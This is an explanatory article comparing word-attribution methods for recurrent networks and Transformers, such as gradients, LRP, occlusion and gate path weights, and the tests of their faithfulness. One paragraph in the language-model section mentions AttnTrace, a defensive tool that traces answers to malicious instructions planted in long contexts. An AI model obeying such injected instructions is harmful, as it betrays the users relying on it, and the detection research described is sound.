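In a real LSTM, the network computes its gates from the words. To see what difference this makes, suppose the forget gate at "Motown" is $\sigma(m + 0.2)$, where $m$ is the word's music value. With $m = 2$ the gate is still 0.9, so the memory and the score don't change. But the gradient for "Motown" gains a second term:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_3} = 0.6\,(-1,\,0) + 0.89 \times 0.09\,(0,\,1) = (-0.6,\;0.08)$$

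The sentiment value in the memory is −0.89 when the network reaches "Motown", and the slope of the sigmoid at this gate value is 0.09. Gradient × input rises from −0.12 to 0.04, so "Motown" now supports the class. The word still adds a little positive sentiment, but it also keeps the forget gate open, which preserves the effect of "hate". The length of the gradient hardly changes, from 0.600 to 0.605, so it does not reflect this change of sign.

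The other methods no longer agree with gradient × input. Replacing the vector for "Motown" with zeros lowers the forget gate to 0.55 and the score to 0.49, so occlusion gives the word 0.19. LRP with the gate rule of Arras and colleagues still gives −0.12. All three values are correct, but they measure different things. Gradient × input estimates the gate's effect from its slope, occlusion lets the gate change fully, and LRP holds it fixed.

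A full LSTM adds more terms. If we follow only the word's own content through the memory cell and hold every gate fixed, the gradient of word $j$ is

$$W_{cx}^T\big[(1-\tilde c_j^{\,2})\circ w_j\circ o_T\circ(1-\tanh^2 c_T)\circ v_c\big]$$

where $v_c$ holds the last layer's weights for the target class. The gate path weight $w_j$ is still there, but the slopes of two tanh functions now multiply it. If either function is saturated, the gradient can be tiny even when the gates preserve almost all the content.

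The rest of the gradient passes through the gates and the hidden state. *The RNN Homunculus* (Fan, Manolache and van Gemert, 2026) analyses two simplified networks, minGRU and minLSTM, whose gates and new content depend only on the current word. In these networks, the derivative of one hidden state with respect to an earlier one is exactly the product of the gates between them. A word's gradient still has an extra term for the word's effect on its own gates, as with "Motown".

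In an ordinary LSTM, the hidden state also affects every gate at the next word. Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *h-detach*, split each backward step into a part $A_t$, which follows the memory cell, and a part $B_t$, which passes through the hidden state. Over two steps the gradient contains

$$(A_2 + B_2)(A_1 + B_1) = A_2A_1 + A_2B_1 + B_2A_1 + B_2B_1$$

Only the product $A_2A_1$, which corresponds to the gate path weight, stays on the memory cell's path throughout. The entries of $B_t$ grow with the network's weights, so when those weights are large, the other products can be much larger than $A_2A_1$.

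Kanuparthi and colleagues reduced this effect by randomly blocking the hidden-state path during training. When an LSTM had to reproduce symbols after a delay of 300 steps, ordinary training reached about 82% accuracy at best, while their method reached 100%. This suggests that the memory cell's path matters for learning long-distance connections. An early word could therefore have a high gate path weight while its gradient mostly reflects other paths.

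The network also has to learn which words its gates should keep, and the gradients that train the gates can vanish too. Fan and colleagues trained networks to compare two tokens separated by irrelevant ones. When the two tokens were always at opposite ends of the sequence, the accuracy of LSTMs and GRUs fell to about 50% on long sequences, which a network can reach by using only one of the tokens. When 20% of the training examples had both tokens near the end, accuracy on the long-distance examples stayed at about 90% or higher. A low gate path weight for an early word may therefore mean that the network never learned to keep the word, even though the task requires it.

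### Properties of the measures

The table compares the measures in their basic forms. It separates the gates of the network that Li and colleagues built in 2015 from the gate path weights of an ordinary LSTM.

| | Gradient length | Gradient × input | Deviation score | 2015 gates | Gate path weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the target class | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Depends on context | Yes | Yes | Only through the sentence average | Yes | Yes |
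| Depends on word order | If the model does | If the model does | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shows support or opposition | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Special training | None | None | Word vectors learned for the task | A new network | None |
| Computation | One forward and one backward pass | One forward and one backward pass | An average of word vectors | One forward pass | One forward pass and products of gates |
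| Models covered | Any differentiable model | Any differentiable model | Models with word vectors learned for the task | The modified recurrent network | LSTMs; similar weights exist for other gated recurrent networks |

Combining a gate score with the last layer's weights, as Murdoch and Szlam did, adds both a target class and a sign.

*Contrast-CAT* (2025), which proposes a scoring method for Transformer classifiers, tests whether methods use the target class by comparing each method's rankings for different classes. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was close to 1 for raw attention weights and for rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. It would be exactly 1 for deviation scores and gate path weights, since neither uses the class.

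A correlation of 1 doesn't prove that a method ignores the class, though. With two classes and the log-odds as the target, the gradient's length also ranks the words identically for both classes.

### Published comparisons

No published study appears to compare all three measures from 2015 on the same trained model. Li and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and their gate measure requires a separate network.

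The closest study is by Poerner and colleagues, who applied eight versions of the gradient score and a gate-based decomposition to the same LSTMs and GRUs. They didn't include the deviation score. The eight versions combine three choices: class score or probability, single or integrated gradients, and the L2 norm or the dot product with the word vector. For the decomposition, they used Murdoch and Szlam's second version and adapted it to GRUs by replacing the forget gates with update gates.

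Ghaeini and colleagues found a case where gradients distinguished two networks but attention weights did not. They gave both networks the sentence "A man ordered a book", paired once with a sentence saying that John had ordered a book from Amazon and once with the same sentence about Mary. The smaller network answered "neutral" both times. The larger one correctly judged that "A man ordered a book" follows from the sentence about John, and it labelled the pair with Mary a contradiction.

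The two networks' attention weights looked similar. But the derivatives with respect to the attention scores were concentrated on "ordered" in the smaller network and on the link between each name and "man" in the larger one.

### How much do methods disagree on real text?

Studies of other scoring methods have found large disagreements. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on an LSTM that sorts news into four topics. They compared each method's 11 highest-scoring words, about a quarter of an average text. The plain gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of these words, while two random lists would be expected to share 25%. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top words had the same rank in both lists.

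Such disagreements are a problem in practice. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered them. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey, people either resolved the disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

Kendall's τ is a common measure of agreement. It is the number of word pairs that two methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In "I hate Motown", the gradient's length and the deviation score both rank "I" lowest but put "hate" and "Motown" in opposite orders, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

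In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) measured τ on 500 examples from each of five datasets, using a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The methods included LIME, which fits a linear model to the predictions for altered copies of a text, and DeepLIFT, which works much like LRP but explains the difference from a reference input. The table shows some of the results for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

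| Pair of methods | Bidirectional LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Across all five datasets, the average rank correlation between methods other than attention was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. If there are no ties, two methods put about 71% of word pairs in the same order on the LSTM and 55% on DistilBERT, compared with 50% by chance. So methods that agree on an LSTM may not agree on a Transformer.

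Rank correlations can exaggerate disagreement, because they count the order of two unimportant words as much as that of two important ones. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.90, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and another gives them 0.85, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. Both give the first word by far the highest score, but Kendall's τ is zero because they reverse the order of the other three. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is above 0.99. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) argues that Pearson's correlation is the better choice for comparing methods.

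Comparing only the highest-scoring words avoids this problem, but the results still vary between studies. Krishna and colleagues found that gradient-based methods agreed relatively well with each other. But *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) reports that every pair that included gradient × input or integrated gradients, both gradient-based methods, was in the group with the least agreement. On text summarization, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports rank correlations between 0.17 and 0.44, and LIME was among the methods that differed most from the others.

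Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, compared the top 20 tokens from each of five methods. On average, two methods shared about eight or nine tokens, or 27% of all the tokens on either list. They conclude that methods agree more in categories the model classifies well. But they used only one abstract per category, and the model classified all five correctly. Jukić and colleagues found very low agreement on examples that were easy for a model to learn, so high accuracy doesn't reliably go with high agreement.

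Measures can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to different assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent or which reference input to use. They argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. Neely and colleagues also reject agreement as a test of quality, because several rankings may describe the same model equally well. For example, if two words together create a contradiction, there may be no correct answer to which matters more.

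Even methods that estimate the same quantity can disagree. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, which average a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. In tests by Neely and colleagues, the average τ between them was only 0.28 across both models, and 0.04 on the treebank with DistilBERT. Accurate estimates would agree given the same reference input and the same definition of an absent word, so at least one method must often approximate Shapley values poorly.

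## Which scores hold up when they are tested?

A heatmap that highlights "hate" in "I hate the movie" looks right because a person would pick the same word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. People can't judge faithfulness by looking at a heatmap, because they would already have to know how the model works, which is what the heatmap is meant to show.

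The words a network relies on can differ from the words a person would mark as relevant. Poerner and colleagues found the surname "Kolstad" 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network can easily learn the name as a sign of that topic. In one post, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the name, but the person who had marked the relevant words by hand did not. If we graded LRP by its agreement with that person, we would count this against it.

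An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the better-looking explanations, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

Researchers therefore can't rely on human approval to test faithfulness. They can instead remove the high-scoring words and measure how the prediction changes, or set up a task in which they know which words the model uses.

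### How people misread heatmaps

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap can mislead readers. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words coloured at random. For each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words was to the model.

The ratings should have depended only on colour. Colour did have by far the largest effect, but ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, possibly because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. People were partly rating what they would have found important themselves. For example, one participant gave a red full stop only a 3, explaining that it wasn't clear why a full stop would matter.

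Word length again had an effect in a German study about fact checking and in a third study that used real integrated gradients scores. The sentiment effect did not reappear in the third study, and the German study didn't test for it. Showing the scores as bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length.

### Erasing a word

Two of the four researchers behind the 2015 measures, Jiwei Li and Dan Jurafsky, soon turned to removing words. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, criticize the gradient score for assuming that the class score is a linear combination of the inputs, which they call an overly strong assumption. They erase a word and measure the relative change in the loss for the correct label:

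$$I = \frac{L_{\text{without the word}} - L}{L}$$

They average this over all the test examples that contain the word. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but their results match this version.)

In the bidirectional LSTM, "greatest" had an importance of 9.5, compared with 5.6 in the ordinary LSTM and 0.7 in the simple recurrent network. This fits the heatmaps of the 2015 study, in which the LSTMs focused more sharply on sentiment words. However, dividing by the original loss inflates the scores of confident models. If erasing a word reduces the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.35, its importance is about 103, while a drop from 0.60 to 0.35 gives an importance of about 1. Some of the difference between the networks may therefore reflect differences in confidence.

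A word's importance can also be negative, which means the model does better without it. The lowest score, −0.90, went to "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The review is negative, and erasing this word of praise cut the loss by 90%. Such words show where the model goes wrong, for example when a negative review concedes a good point.

### Removing words in order of their scores

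Erasure can also test other scores. If a method has found the words that support a prediction, removing them should change the prediction more than removing random words. In 2019, Arras and colleagues ran this test on the bidirectional LSTM from the 2015 study.

The experimenters used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. Each method scored the words once, with the true class as the target, and the experimenters then removed one, two or three words from each sentence. For sentences that the network had classified correctly, they removed the highest-scoring words first, which should make accuracy fall. For misclassified sentences, they removed the lowest-scoring words first. Those words should count against the true class, so removing them should make accuracy rise.

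The results are summarized on a scale where the change in accuracy from removing random words counts as 0 and the change from removing words chosen by occlusion counts as 100. If random removal lowers accuracy by 10 points and occlusion lowers it by 50, a method that lowers it by 24 points scores 100 × (24 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 35.

| Method | Highest scores first, correctly classified sentences | Lowest scores first, misclassified sentences |
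|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient (squared length) | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| LRP | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, change in class score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |

The gradient finds some of the words that matter, but gradient × input does almost twice as well and LRP almost three times as well. The order of the top few methods in the first column means little, because the standard deviations were as high as 16.

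The −18 means that removing the words with the smallest gradients corrected fewer mistakes than removing words at random. Words with small gradients are mostly function words such as "into" and "that", and the network makes the same mistake without them. Correcting a mistake requires removing a word that pushes the network towards the wrong class. Such a word often has a large gradient, so removing the smallest gradients tends to miss it, while random removal occasionally includes it. The figure is negative because the gradient score has no sign to show whether a word pushes towards the right or wrong class. It doesn't mean that the gradient measures sensitivity badly.

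Comparing the two versions of occlusion helps explain part of LRP's lower result in the second column. A prediction becomes correct only when the true class scores higher than every other class. If removing a word raises the true class's score by 1 and a rival's by 2, the true class falls further behind. Occlusion based on the class score misses this, as does LRP, because both consider only the true class's score. LRP's result of 49 is almost the same as the 50 for this version of occlusion, so applying LRP to the difference between class scores might improve its result.

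LRP did well only with the rule that gives a gate no relevance. When Arras and colleagues split relevance equally between the gate and the signal, LRP scored −3 and 3, no better than random removal.

### Objections to deletion

Removing a word can leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may then change because the text is broken, not because the word mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a formal condition that masking a word is a valid test only if the model's training included masked text. The treebank networks partly meet this condition because they trained on phrases as well as whole sentences, but a sentence with a gap in the middle is still unusual. Arras and colleagues also tried replacing the word vectors with zeros and got similar results, so the outcome doesn't depend on one way of removing a word.

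*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also objects to gradients because they measure the effect of a tiny change, while people want to know the effect of removing or replacing a whole word. By this standard, the gradient's low scores in the deletion test show that it fails to predict what users care about, even if the derivatives are correct.

The scale favours occlusion because occlusion blanks a word and records the change in probability, which is nearly what the test does. Its score of 100 is therefore no evidence that it is the most faithful method. LRP and contextual decomposition don't have this advantage, so their scores of 97 and 92 are more convincing.

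Deletion also works poorly when several words support the same prediction. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", removing either word may change nothing, because the other is enough for a negative prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that the parts of the input contribute independently.

### A task with a known answer

Arras and colleagues also built a task in which arithmetic determines the right scores. An LSTM reads a list of numbers, two of which are marked, and has to add the marked numbers or subtract the second from the first. Each number is given as a vector with two entries, the first used for marked numbers and the second for all others, and the unused entry is zero.

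Suppose the numbers are 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and the second and fourth are marked. For subtraction the answer is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the scores should be 0, 0.9, 0 and −0.8. The 50 LSTMs trained for each task had a single memory position each, and all of them learned the task almost perfectly.

On addition, gradient × input, occlusion, LRP and contextual decomposition all passed. Their scores had correlations above 0.999 with the marked numbers, and the other numbers got almost nothing. Subtraction gave very different results:

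| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of the scores on the two marked numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| LRP | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |

Subtraction, unlike addition, requires the network to keep track of which number came first, and it uses its gates for this. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because every training example had two marked numbers, so the network's output is unreliable when one is missing. This doesn't explain why three quarters of the total went to unmarked numbers. A likely reason is that blanking an unmarked number produces a vector of two zeros, which also never occurred in training. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition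 fails because the gates are saturated, which would make its way of splitting them up inaccurate.

They left the plain gradient out of the table because it did poorly. It was unlikely to pass, because it correctly measures how sensitive the sum is to each entry, while the task is to score how much each entry contributes. In a network that adds correctly, the derivative with respect to a marked number is 1 whatever the number is. The derivative with respect to the empty first entry of an unmarked number should also be about 1, since putting a number there would change the sum.

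The task also suits gradient × input particularly well, because the correct output is a linear function of the marked numbers and gradient × input is exact for linear functions. The method's good result here is compatible with its 66 in the deletion test, where the network was far from linear. Arras and colleagues describe the task as a necessary but not sufficient test, and because the problem is so simple, failing it is more informative than passing.

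### LSTMs with weights set by hand

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) chose every weight in the networks, so their workings were fully known. One task was to detect whether a string of letters contained an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it, or one of three similar pairs. Hao built two LSTMs for this task. The first counts letters and pairs in its memory cell. The second works as a finite-state automaton, a machine that keeps one current state and updates it at each letter. Both networks classify every string correctly.

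Deleting a letter from such a string leaves another valid string, so the objection about broken sentences doesn't apply. Hao deleted the highest-scoring letter, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until no pair was left. The table shows the average share of the string that had to be deleted, so lower is better.

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
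| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Sum of the derivatives | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

On the automaton network, only occlusion did much better than chance. Gradient × input and LRP gave all the credit to the last letter, although the letter that started the pair mattered just as much. But on the counting network, occlusion wrongly gave both copies of "a" in "aacb" a score of zero, because either one is enough to form a pair with "b".

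The row for the derivatives doesn't test the 2015 gradient score, because Hao added up the derivatives with their signs. Opposite values cancelled, which wouldn't have happened with absolute or squared derivatives. In another task, comparing the number of "a"s and "b"s, this made every score exactly zero.

Hao's networks are also more extreme than most trained ones, with many gates set almost exactly to 1, which makes gradients vanish. The results show that these methods can fail badly, but not how often they fail in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to have such counterexamples, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose information. They recommend asking which models and tasks a method explains faithfully *enough* to be useful.

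### Mixed documents and verb agreement

Poerner and colleagues designed two tests that use trained networks and don't delete anything. The first uses the hybrid documents mentioned earlier, each made of ten shuffled sentences. The highest-scoring word should come from a document of the predicted class. In the second, an LSTM reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. If the prediction is correct, the highest-scoring word should be the verb's subject.

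The table shows how often each method passed on LSTMs. The gate-based decomposition is Murdoch and Szlam's corrected score. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, fits a linear model to the network's predictions for short pieces of the text.

| Method | Yelp reviews, two classes | Newsgroup posts, 20 classes | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 67% | 25% | 63% |
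| Gradient × input | 81% | 59% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 85% | 60% | 78% |
| Occlusion | 74% | 60% | 86% |
| Gate-based decomposition | 92% | 77% | 86% |
| LRP | 91% | 79% | 86% |
| LIMSSE | 93% | 83% | 67% |
| Random word | 70% | 22% | 27% |

The ranking is similar to the one from the deletion test, with LRP well ahead of gradient × input and the gradient's length last. On the hybrid documents, the gradient's length did about as well as picking a word at random. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to the length having no sign. A hybrid review contains both praise and complaints, and a strong complaint can have a large gradient even when the network labels the review positive. Even the 63% on verbs is below the 66% from always choosing the word just before the verb.

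The gate-based decomposition matched LRP on LSTMs but was less reliable on other recurrent networks. Poerner and colleagues advise against it because it misses information that travels outside the memory cell. LIMSSE did best on the hybrid documents but not on verbs, where its pieces of at most six words are often too short to include both a verb and its subject.

Both tests rest on assumptions about what the network uses. A positive review can contain negative sentences, so the highest-scoring word may be a good choice even if it comes from the "wrong" document. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to the plural, but the test counts only the subject, "events", as correct. Such errors lower the scores of all methods, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the percentages.

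### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty by controlling what the model learned. They inserted invented tokens into copies of real texts and labeled the copies according to those tokens. These examples made the training data 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token means "positive" and another means "negative". In the second, a token determines the label only if another special token is also in the text. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label, and neither token predicts anything on its own. For both two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some of the original texts, without changing the labels.

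They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts with planted tokens, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The first group of models must therefore have relied on the planted tokens. Sarpong and Commey point out that words chosen by human annotators can't provide this kind of certainty.

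The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method puts at the top of its ranking on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For the two-token rules, a method that always finds only one of the tokens scores 0.50.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | LSTM, order | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | BERT, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
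| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Which of the two basic gradient scores is better depends on the model. On the LSTM, gradient × input was better, as in the other tests. On BERT, the gradient's length was almost perfect and gradient × input was poor. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry signals past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. This agrees with the verb test described earlier, where the plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP on BERT-base. But the plain gradient did far worse than AttnLRP on the Llama models in that test, so a score that works on BERT doesn't necessarily work on other Transformers.

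The missing sign does less harm here because a developer looking for a shortcut wants to know which tokens the model relies on, whichever class they favour. In the hybrid documents, a method also had to distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it.

In the same experiment, combining a word's derivatives with the L1 or L2 norm gave practically the same results. The plain average, which lets positive and negative values cancel, scored between 0.34 and 0.46 on BERT. For integrated gradients on BERT, replacing the zero-vector baseline with BERT's mask token raised the one-token result from 0.29 to 0.71.

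A method that finds an easy shortcut may miss harder ones. On long film reviews, gradient × input on the LSTM scored 1.00 when the shortcut was one token but 0.35 when it was two. The LSTM's gradient norm also missed most of the single tokens planted in Wikipedia comments, scoring 0.37. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Bastings and colleagues did not test LRP.

### Tests on language models

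Security research on large language models also uses planted text. *AttnTrace* (2025) traces a model's answer back to malicious instructions hidden in a long context. On one set of questions, 95% of the passages it identified were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious passages. For an earlier method, TracLLM, both figures were 80%. The experimenters know which passages they planted, so they can check whether the method found the right ones. But the method uses attention weights to score whole passages, so the result is not evidence about gradient scores for single words.

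Deletion is still a common test for single tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces the vectors of the top-scoring tokens with zeros and measures how far the probability of the correct next token falls. It then keeps only those tokens and checks whether the probability stays high. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses a deletion test on six language models. Both tests face the objection that a prompt with blanked tokens may be unlike anything in training.

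*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests scores by steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, instead of by deletion. It compares the scores of 116 features, which are patterns in that activity, with the effect of steering each one. Scores from integrated gradients and from SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, had correlations of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects and no significant correlation with their direction. The paper tests internal features rather than words, but the weak correlations show that a widely used method can poorly predict the effect of an intervention.

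Researchers still have no agreed test for whether these scores are faithful to the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary with the task and model.

### The deviation score and raw gate values

None of these comparisons includes the deviation score or raw gate values. The gate-based decomposition comes closest, but it combines the gates with each word's content and the last layer's weights, so its good results on LSTMs don't show that the gates alone would do well.

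Squared distances and gate values are never negative, so both scores would fail the subtraction task, which requires a negative score for the second number. As with the gradient, this failure would only confirm that the scores have no sign.

A fairer test would be to train an LSTM from scratch on texts with planted shortcut tokens. This would also meet the condition that Li and colleagues set for the deviation score. If training moves the vectors of indicator words away from those of other words, the planted tokens should lie far from the average word vector of their sentence. If the gates preserve the information the network uses, those tokens should also have the largest gate path weights.
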